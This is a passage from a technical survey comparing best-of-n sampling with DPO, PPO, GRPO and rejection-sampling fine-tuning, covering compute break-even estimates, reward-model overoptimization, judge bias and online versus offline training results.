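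Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization directly. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of those labels. The team then optimized against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward from best-of-n follows

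$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model and the amount of data ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL penalty). They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. In an invented example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the true reward peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers. Sixteen answers already give 0.90, and 1,000 give 0.95. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve, and in their experiments it reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

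The amount of preference data also limits how many samples are worth drawing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. The law fits experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters closely, for best-of-n as well as for another way of shifting a model towards high scores. For best-of-n, $K$ is close to $\log n$, so beyond some point a larger n only helps if the reward model has more data. The law leaves out constant factors, so it does not say exactly where that point is.

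In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a baseline for dialogue because the win rate stopped improving at about that number of samples. DPO did as well or better. They also treated best-of-128 as a rough proxy for PPO, because they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model on this task. But Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO can reach different peaks with the same reward model, which makes best-of-128 a weak substitute for PPO. The dialogue experiment therefore doesn't settle how DPO compares with a well-trained PPO model.

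### How soon training pays for itself

Rafailov and colleagues call best-of-n computationally impractical even for moderate n. By the operation counts given earlier, whether this is true depends on how many answers are served. With 10,000 preference pairs and 8 billion parameters in both models, DPO takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ more operations than training the reward model that best-of-16 needs. Best-of-16 adds about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations to every answer served, so DPO takes fewer operations in total after about 650 answers.

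The model's size cancels out of this calculation, and so does the length of the answers if it is the same in training and in use. With $N$ preference pairs, DPO breaks even after

$$\frac{2N}{2n-1}$$

answers, slightly more than the number of pairs divided by n. With 10,000 pairs, this is about 2,900 answers against best-of-4 and only about 80 against best-of-128. A public service would reach any of these numbers quickly. Someone who wants answers to a few hundred questions would use less compute with best-of-16.

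The result changes if the reward model already exists, if training needs many runs or if the rival method is online reinforcement learning:

| Compared with best-of-16 | Extra training operations | Break-even, in answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, reward model trained for best-of-n | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 650 |
| DPO, reward model already available | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2,600 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per prompt, same reward model | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 15,500 |
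| DPO, 20 full runs to find good settings | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |

The GRPO row adds the operations for scoring the rollouts to the earlier figure. The last row assumes that the reward model needed only one run.

A much longer training run has a much higher break-even point. At the 21 trillion operations per second calculated earlier for a small GRPO run, the extra work for one best-of-16 answer takes about 12 seconds. At that rate, the 100,000 processor-hours of Khatri and colleagues' long run would cover the extra work for about 30 million such answers. Their faster hardware would raise that number, but the longer answers that reasoning models write would lower it.

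The cost of labels doesn't affect the comparison when both methods need the same ones. But a team that downloads a free reward model can run best-of-n without buying any labels. The same 12 seconds cost just under one cent at the H100 price given earlier, so if the team has to spend $6,700 on human labels to use DPO instead, DPO breaks even only after about 700,000 answers. The team could avoid that expense by using the reward model to label the pairs.

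All these figures assume that the trained model is as good as best-of-16. If it is only as good as best-of-4, the fair baseline is best-of-4, which needs much less compute to run. The calculation therefore requires an estimate of the n at which best-of-n matches the trained model.

### Measuring the exchange rate

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured this number for models that turn text into images. The exchange rate is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the untrained model is as accurate as one sample from the trained model:

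$$n^{*}=\min\{\,n\ge 1:\ A(n)\ge a\,\},$$

where $A(n)$ is the accuracy of best-of-n and $a$ is the accuracy of the trained model. The main experiment compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a public version that other researchers had trained using reinforcement learning. Their reward came from a program that detects the objects in an image and checks their number, colour and position.

The test used 398 new prompts in the same style, such as one asking for a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic checks, one by an object detector and one by a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar recorded the choice of picker, the value n = 16 and the main comparison in a time-stamped plan.

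With one image per prompt, the untrained model was correct on 41.2% of prompts and the trained model on 68.0%. With a perfect selector, which picks a correct image whenever the judges would pass at least one, the untrained model needed 7.5 images per prompt to match the trained model's one-image rate (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). Three images would have been enough if every prompt had a 41.2% chance of success. More were needed because successes are concentrated on the easy prompts, and repeated sampling helps little on prompts where the model nearly always fails.

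No picker is perfect in practice. Bhatnagar used a different vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which answered one yes-or-no question about each image. Given 16 images per prompt, it picked a correct one for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 points below the score for a single image from the trained model. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker often chose a wrong image when a correct one was available. Doubling the number of images raised its score only to 60.3%.

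The same picker also raised the trained model's accuracy to 77.8% with 16 images, which put it 19 points ahead at equal compute per prompt. Best-of-n and training can be used together, so they are alternatives only for someone who wants to avoid the expense of one of them.

The two automatic judges disagreed about the 9.3-point gap, so people judged the images as well. They found best-of-16 behind by 5.5 points in one check and by 6.5 in another, which used a new set of images. Almost all of the difference came from the 79 prompts that asked for a position. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen base image minus that of one image from the trained model, in points, as judged by people:

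| Picker | Base images | All prompts | No position (319) | Position (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| The two automatic judges | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
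| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

On prompts that didn't ask for a position, a person choosing from only about three of the base model's images could match one image from the trained model. On prompts that did, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while one image from the trained model was correct for 92%. The overall number of base-model images needed to match one from the trained model therefore depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. Based on the figures from the first check, the two methods would have tied if about 6% of the prompts had asked for a position instead of 20%.

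The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others, because one person judged the base images for a prompt one after another, which may have made them more lenient. Two researchers supplied nearly all the human labels. The test prompts also followed the templates used in the reinforcement learning, which may have favoured the trained model. A second image model, FLUX.1-dev, had a similar gap of 8.1 points when scored by the automatic judges, but no person checked its images.

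Generating and scoring 16 images took 28.7 seconds on an A100 processor, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image from the trained model. Each 1,000 processor-hours of training therefore pays for itself after

$$\frac{3{,}600\times 1{,}000}{28.7-1.75}\approx 134{,}000$$

prompts. The owner of the training code puts the actual training at about 2,000 processor-hours, or about 267,000 prompts. Bhatnagar also cites a newer method that reaches a similar benchmark score with far less training and would break even after about 36,000.

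### Why the picker must not be the judge

Suppose all 16 images for a prompt are wrong, and a judge mistakenly passes 10% of wrong images. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the 16 is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. If the same judge both picks and scores the image, best-of-16 will appear to succeed on 81% of such prompts, while a system that draws one image will appear to succeed on 10%. This error grows with n, so best-of-n seems to keep improving as n increases.

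A perfect picker has this problem by definition, since it uses the judges' verdicts. By those verdicts, about eight base images matched one image from the trained model, but when people checked the image the judges chose from eight, it was 9.3 points behind. The error can also go the other way, because the automatic judges reject some correct images. A person found a correct image among the same eight for 79.1% of prompts, but the judges' choice was correct for only 69.8%.

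Using different models to pick and judge images may not be enough if they make similar mistakes. Bhatnagar's vision-language judge passed 34.7% of the wrong images that the vision-language picker had chosen, but only 18.8% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker had preferred each of its choices to 15 others, so its wrong choices tended to contain errors that such models overlook. By this judge alone, best-of-16 was 0.5 points ahead of the trained model, but people found it 5.5 points behind on the same images.

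The detector was biased in the trained model's favour. It passed 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images, a gap of 10.8 points. The detector resembled the reward used in training, so the trained model had learned to make images that this kind of program accepts. A fair judge must therefore differ from both the training reward and the picker. When that is not possible, people should check the images that the picker chose, because a judge can be accurate on random images but much less accurate on selected ones.

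### A few hundred samples or a million

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known comparison of this kind for language models. It uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. This equals the accuracy of best-of-k sampling if a correct answer is always picked when there is one. Across several model families, training algorithms and tests of mathematics, code and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than their base models at k = 1 but worse when k was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The paper concludes that this kind of training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

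In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B to write programs that draw a described scene, rewarding it for the similarity between the drawing and the description. They compared best-of-n curves from different stages of training and estimated that the earliest checkpoint would need between one million and 100 million samples to match the later ones. They put the equivalent figure from the reasoning paper at 100 to 1,000 samples.

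Chen and colleagues fitted straight lines to the measured differences and extended them to the point where the difference would vanish, rather than drawing a million samples. Their baseline model had already had 30 steps of reinforcement learning. The similarity model that supplied the reward was also used to select the drawings and to score them. Its errors favour best-of-n, because a drawing it overrates is more likely to be selected and then scores too well. But the later models had also trained longer to raise its scores, so the net bias is unclear. The estimate is good evidence that the number of samples needed is large, but not of its exact size.

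The two results are compatible if the untrained models started from very different success rates. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the number of tries needed to solve it with probability $a$ is

$$n=\frac{\log(1-a)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

A model that succeeds on 10% of tries needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds on 1% needs about 230, and one that succeeds on 0.1% needs about 2,300. Qwen 2.5 7B was very poor at drawing before training, scoring 8.8 out of 100 on a benchmark for combining objects correctly. It scored 60.8 after training. Qwen models had seen much more mathematics than drawing code, which may be why sampling works so much better for mathematics.

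Bhatnagar's position prompts show the same dependence within a single model. In up to 128 tries, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the trained model did not. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved 10 of those 20. Some of what looks like a new ability is therefore a rare success that training has made common, but the base model produced no correct image for the other ten prompts. Bhatnagar also cites later work on language models, where the results are divided. In one study, models trained for longer solved new problems, while in others, trained models rarely solved problems that the base model had missed on every try.

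Pass@k overstates what best-of-n can do for a user, because a verifier for mathematics needs a known solution and a user who asks a new question doesn't have one. A reward model then has to pick the answer, and it will sometimes pick a wrong one when a correct one is available. Pass@k is more realistic for code that comes with tests. Bhatnagar found one similar case, in which images had to contain a given text and a text-recognition program could check them during use. There, the base model matched the trained one with 5.6 images.

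### One reward model may not suit both methods

Giving both methods the same reward model to equalize annotation can still favour one of them. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the first of three answers whether they score 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 or 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, because they determine how strongly each update pushes the model towards the better answers.

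Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning with that reward model can still be very slow if it gives similar scores to the answers that the model being trained is likely to write. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold lower variance makes the bound ten times as large.

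One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with different reward models. One reward model ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores with a variance of only 0.11. The others ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first few passes over the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more later, when Pythia began to exploit errors in the reward models.

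Keeping the reward model fixed is therefore reasonable for finding the cause of a gain, but a comparison for a buyer should pair each method with the reward model that suits it best, trained on the same labels. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differs between language models, so a reward model that works for one starting model may put either method at a disadvantage with another.

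### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A team can also draw the extra samples during training and teach the model to produce the winning answers in one try. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, began by working out the exact distribution of best-of-n answers. When answers rarely repeat, it is

$$\pi_{n}(y)\approx n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{\,n-1},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that a random answer from the starting model scores no higher than $y$. At n = 16, an answer better than half of the others becomes about 2,000 times less likely than before, while one near the top becomes up to 16 times more likely.

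This is also the exact solution of the usual reinforcement learning objective when the reward is $\log p(y)$ and the penalty strength $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. Best-of-16 therefore corresponds to $\beta=1/15$. In principle, a trained model can reproduce best-of-n with a single answer per question, so any shortfall comes from the training.

Training a model directly to imitate best-of-n sampling with a large n would take many samples per prompt. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by training the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling, then repeating the step with the improved model. The better of two best-of-2 answers is a best-of-4 answer, so each round doubles n, and ten rounds would correspond to best-of-1,024. Their practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer from the model being trained and two from a slowly updated copy. It trains the model towards the better of the copy's two answers, and away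 from its own answer if that is worse than both. Google used J-BOND to fine-tune several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at four penalty strengths. But J-BOND generated three answers per prompt while the standard algorithm generated two, so it sampled 50% more at each step. A comparison at equal compute would have to give the standard algorithm a third answer per prompt.

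## Offline training against online reinforcement learning on the same data

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, which for DPO can be ones that other models wrote years earlier. In online training, such as J-BOND, the model writes new answers as it trains, and a reward model or verifier scores them. Both can use the same human labels, because the reward model in PPO, an online method, learns from the same kind of preference pairs that DPO trains on directly. That reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the pairs, so it isn't obvious that the extra sampling should help.

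### What online training adds

If a team has 10,000 preference pairs, DPO only requires training the model on those pairs. With PPO, the team first trains a reward model on them, then repeatedly has the main model write answers, scores those answers with the reward model, and updates the main model using the scores.

The new answers contain the model's current mistakes. If the model often invents references but none of the 10,000 pairs includes an invented one, DPO has no example to correct the habit with, while a reward model may give such answers a low score as soon as they appear. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that fresh data exposes ranking errors that fixed comparisons can hide, but that online training is still limited to what the model produces. Online training also takes compute to generate and score every new answer.

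Reinforcement learning also uses the failures among these answers by making them less likely. Training on a failed answer takes as much compute as training on a good one of the same length, and RFT saves that compute by discarding failures. DPO learns from bad answers too, but only from those in its dataset.

Repeating the loop keeps the samples up to date with the model, which after a few hundred updates may have stopped making its original mistakes and started making others. The main drawback is that training takes longer, because a team can't generate all the answers in advance when later ones depend on earlier updates.

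| Method | Who writes the training answers | Learns from bad answers | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | No | Never |
| RFT, one round | The starting model | No | Never |
| RFT, several rounds | The latest model | No | Every round |
| DPO | Often other models | Yes | Never |
| Semi-online DPO | A recent version of the model | Yes | Every few updates |
| PPO and GRPO | The current model | Yes | Every update or nearly so |

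No comparison can equalize all of this at once. Giving PPO and DPO the same 10,000 pairs equalizes annotation, but by the earlier counts, PPO with one rollout per prompt takes about 1.9 times as many operations as DPO, including the reward model's training. Giving RFT and GRPO the same number of rollouts equalizes sampling, but RFT trains on fewer distinct answers and usually passes over them several times.

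### DPO against PPO in 2024

By early 2024, DPO was behind many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, looked for the reason, beginning with a small counterexample. A model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C. The only preference pair says that A is better than B. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of A and B after training, the DPO loss is

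$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big),$$

which reaches its minimum when $b=0$, regardless of C. A model that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although no label says anything about C. PPO can't end up there, because the KL penalty rules out answers that the starting model never gives.

The team then trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The starting model had learned from Alpaca, whose answers look quite different from those in the preference data. Separate scoring models judged the results:

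| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO repeated four times on new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
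| PPO after SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

PPO scored 44 points higher than plain DPO on safety. Changes to the data closed 40 points of that gap without any new samples, so most of it came from data poorly suited to DPO. But no version of DPO was both as safe and as helpful as PPO.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. Repeating DPO on new answers narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

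The results for code are harder to interpret. Given five attempts per introductory programming problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% after repeated DPO and 44.4% after PPO. With 7 billion parameters, PPO scored 29.4%, slightly below SFT's 30.0%. On a harder set of contest problems, the DPO model solved nothing and wrote meaningless fragments, although the SFT model had solved 15.2%. That DPO run clearly broke down, so its score is little evidence of how DPO would perform with other settings. PPO also broke down before Xu and colleagues improved its settings, falling to 18.0% on the introductory problems.

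Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, matched the labels more strictly. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, using up to 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs and its prompts came from the same dataset, so only the extra rollouts and the compute differed. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average). Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to reason step by step, which may explain their 1.3-point lead in reasoning.

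The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 preference datasets, the DPO models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model they started from. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, rates each answer overall and on separate qualities such as helpfulness. Averaging the separate ratings instead of using the overall one raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as switching from DPO to PPO did on average.

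PPO can also use resources that DPO can't. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of gains in school mathematics. With the larger reward model and unlabelled mathematics prompts, PPO reached 62% accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark, compared with 46% for the SFT model. A team with plenty of compute and unlabelled prompts therefore has more reason to choose PPO than the 0.7-point difference alone.

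### Why the order of the samples matters

DPO and PPO models differ in both their loss function and the samples they train on. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in loss by using IPO, a close relative of DPO, for both offline and online training. The offline version trained on the answers in the dataset. The online version trained on pairs of answers that the model generated, labelled by a preference model trained on the same dataset. An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of human raters, provided the original labels and judged the results.

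Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), with larger margins on summaries and helpfulness. It also did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, which Tang and colleagues used as their budget instead of compute. The peak win rates are the better evidence, because Gao and colleagues, whose set-up Tang's team borrowed, had warned against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

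Unequal compute probably doesn't explain the result. The online runs all used the same settings and lasted 4,000 updates, while the offline runs covered several learning rates and penalty strengths and lasted up to 20,000 updates. By the operation counts used earlier, a 20,000-update offline run takes about three times as many operations as a 4,000-update online run, not counting the training of the preference model.

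In the most informative experiment, the team saved every answer and label from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the data in its original order reproduced the online run. When the data was shuffled, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, though it came close to the online result on the fourth, general chat. A wider range of answers is therefore not enough to explain the advantage of online training. The model has to learn from answers generated by roughly its current version.

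Offline training still improved only slightly on the starting model even when both answers in every pair came from the finished online model, which wrote better answers. Offline models were better at telling which of two answers in the dataset was preferred. They were right in 60% to 70% of cases, compared with less than half for the online models, even though the online models wrote better answers. Most of these experiments used models with 770 million parameters. The gap persisted in the larger models tested, but none of them were state-of-the-art at the time.

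Slight shuffling did no harm, so samples can be a little out of date. This matters for the training budget because slightly old samples are much easier to generate in parallel.

### How fresh the samples have to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the age of the samples directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and copied the updated weights to the model that writes the answers every update, every 5, 10 or 100 updates, or never. A verifier chose the preference pairs for mathematics, and a public reward model chose them for ordinary user requests. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a mathematics test, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o as the judge:

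| Training | New weights for sampling | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Unstable |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO | Every 5 updates | Not run | 58.5% |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the online and semi-online versions score about the same on mathematics, and DPO and GRPO differ little on either test. Offline DPO scores clearly lower. Much of the apparent gap between DPO and reinforcement learning therefore comes from training on old samples rather than new ones.

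The 23-point gap on AlpacaEval is much larger than the 0.7 points that Ivison and colleagues found, partly because their average includes factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changes. On AlpacaEval 2.0 alone, their PPO models led by 3.4 points. The two studies also differed in what they held equal. In the 2024 comparison, the reward model was trained only on the pairs that DPO used. In the 2025 one, a ready-made reward model kept scoring new answers, so the online runs received far more labels. Those labels took only compute to produce, but the same design would be very expensive if people had to label every new answer. The user-request runs also made up to 47 passes over 1,000 prompts, which probably puts training on old answers at its greatest disadvantage.

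Online training needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which trained models on school mathematics, a version of GRPO scored slightly below the best offline methods at 0.5 billion parameters and used 46 times as much compute. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, which was 3.6 points above SFT and the largest gain of any method. The paper attributes this to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from. At that size, the methods' scores differed by up to 19.3 points on school mathematics but by no more than half a point on general reasoning tests, so the ranking applied only to the trained task.

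Evidence from image generation suggests that fresh samples help some methods and harm others. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO, but offline SFT beat online SFT by a wide margin. The fixed dataset's preferred images were generally better than those the model generated quickly during training. Quality matters most for SFT because it trains the model to imitate its examples, while DPO can learn from the difference between two mediocre ones. RFT is a form of SFT, so whether it can match reinforcement learning depends on how good its own samples are.

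### Rejection sampling from Llama 2 to RAFT++

Meta relied on rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) for Llama 2 Chat in 2023. According to the company's report, Meta ran several rounds of RFT, each time sampling from the latest version of the model, and added PPO only for the final version. It sampled from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on those answers, so the smaller models also learned from a stronger teacher.

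Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on about 860,000 mathematics problems. They call it RAFT. In each round, the current model writes four answers to each of 1,024 problems and trains on the correct ones. GRPO got the same number of problems and answers per round, and the team tuned every algorithm. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

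| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeated DPO | 48.8% | Not reported |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO to RAFT. It reweights tokens to account for how the model has changed since generating the answers, and it limits the size of each update. RAFT++ trained only on correct answers and achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 95% on the Llama model. Plain RAFT achieved 88% and 84%, respectively.

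The length of training affects the ranking. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++ trains only on successes, which quickly made the model's answers less varied, so the model found fewer new solutions. A team with a small compute budget might therefore prefer RAFT++, while one with a large budget would gain from GRPO.

Failures are not useful when every answer to a problem is wrong, because simple reinforcement learning then makes all of them less likely without a correct one to favour. Xiong and colleagues found that leaving out such problems greatly improved the simple algorithm. GRPO leaves them out automatically, and in their ablations this accounted for most of its advantage over the simple algorithm, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation made little difference.

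RAFT's good results are less surprising in light of its mathematics. The basic update in reinforcement learning follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

If the reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only correct answers contribute, and the rest of the expression is the ordinary SFT update. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore describes RAFT-type methods as a special case of this kind of reinforcement learning. RFT is online reinforcement learning if it draws new samples before every update, and offline training if it draws samples only once.

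### One draw of samples against 300

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested the offline version. The task was to apply a chain of operations to a range of integers. One problem is to take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the lower median, which is 652. A program can generate any number of such problems and check the answers exactly.

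The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA on one of three sets of prompts. The easy set had 100 problems that the model usually solved. The mixed set had 100 of varying difficulty, and the curated set consisted of the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. For RFT, the base model wrote 192 answers to each prompt, and training made several passes over the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 updates with 8 answers to each of 8 prompts, or 19,200 rollouts in total. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for RFT on each set of prompts, 27 runs in all, and used a single published recipe for GRPO. Each figure for accuracy on 300 new problems is an average over three seeds:

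| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | Rollouts, RFT and GRPO | Training tokens, RFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points | 19,200 and 19,200 | 47.2 and 12.4 million |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points | 19,200 and 19,200 | 15.9 and 23.0 million |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 14,016 and 19,200 | 13.4 and 20.6 million |

RFT barely changed the base model's accuracy of 67.3%, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as its gain over the base model. The 95% intervals for all three comparisons exclude zero. Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training but added the other two after seeing the test results.

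Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated prompts came from hard problems. After training on the mixed set, it solved 58% of them, compared with 29% for the base model and no more than 30% for any RFT model. RFT had little to learn from on these problems because the base model rarely solved them. They made up a third of the mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. Chaudhry had expected the curated prompts to give RFT most of GRPO's advantage, since GRPO learns only from prompts that get both correct and incorrect answers.

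A further experiment ran RFT on the curated prompts in three rounds, each with 64 new answers per prompt from the latest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The 30% is rough because scores changed by up to 2.3 points when the same model ran on a different machine, and the three-round version also made more updates.

With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem sample and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference within the margin of error. As in the pass@k studies described earlier, training made solutions more reliable without extending the range of problems the model could solve.

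GRPO's answers grew longer and more often hit the limit of 4,352 tokens, and truncated answers counted as failures. On the test problems, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every truncated RFT answer had been correct and every truncated GRPO answer wrong. On a harder set with larger ranges and more steps, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, so we can't tell from those scores which method generalizes better.

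### What stayed unequal

GRPO had 37% more rollouts in the curated comparison. Its lead was nearly as large on the easy and mixed prompts, where the number of rollouts was equal, so the extra rollouts are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

RFT and GRPO trained on different numbers of tokens, and which trained on more depended on the prompts. GRPO takes 8P operations per token here because the recipe has no KL penalty. If the discarded answers were about as long as the kept ones, RFT used roughly three times as many operations as GRPO on the easy prompts, while GRPO used about 1.5 times as many as RFT on the mixed ones. GRPO led by similar margins in both cases, so total compute is a poor explanation for the gap.

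The tuning is harder to assess. RFT had 27 runs and GRPO appears to have had none, but Chaudhry took GRPO's recipe from a study by Bauer and colleagues that used the same task and model family, so GRPO may benefit from tuning that the budget doesn't count. RFT's best settings scored only a few points above its typical ones on the validation problems, so a longer search over learning rates and passes would probably not have closed the gap. Changing RFT's recipe might have closed it, for example by limiting the number of answers kept from each easy prompt to give the hard ones more weight.

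Including the tuning runs, RFT took 29 processor-hours on the mixed prompts and GRPO took 27. The RFT figure excludes the initial sampling, which all the RFT runs shared. GRPO therefore took no more processor time for someone who has to find good RFT settings but can download a GRPO recipe. Someone who already has settings for both would need 7 processor-hours for RFT training, plus the sampling, compared with 27 for GRPO.

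### Reconciling the two studies

Training on correct answers achieved 84% to 99% of GRPO's gain in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but almost none in Chaudhry's. The scoring method doesn't explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues averaged over 16 random samples per problem, while Chaudhry's main measure takes the model's most probable token at each step. But Chaudhry also reports accuracy over random samples. On that measure, GRPO raised the score from 42.5% to 77.1%, while RFT on the mixed prompts raised it to 54.4%, only about a third of GRPO's gain. Even RFT's smaller gain may be largely due to formatting, since a control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%.

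The age of the samples is a more likely reason. RAFT drew new samples every round, so as the model improved, it could solve harder problems and train on those solutions. Chaudhry's RFT kept the base model's mixture of many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones. The number of prompts probably matters too. RAFT could keep drawing new problems from a pool of 860,000, while Chaudhry's RFT made four to eight passes over answers to at most 100. The partial recovery with three rounds fits this explanation, although Chaudhry points out that GRPO also learns from failures and used a larger learning rate in that comparison.

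Learning from failures may also make old samples less harmful. On mathematics, DPO needed new weights only every 100 updates to match fully online training, whereas three rounds of RFT were far from enough in the counting task. The tasks and models differ, so this is only a possibility. Running RFT on Chaudhry's 100 prompts, with new samples before every update, would separate the effect of old samples from that of learning from failures. If RFT then matched GRPO, old samples would explain the original gap. Any remaining gap would come mainly from the use of failures.

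### What more reinforcement learning does to the model

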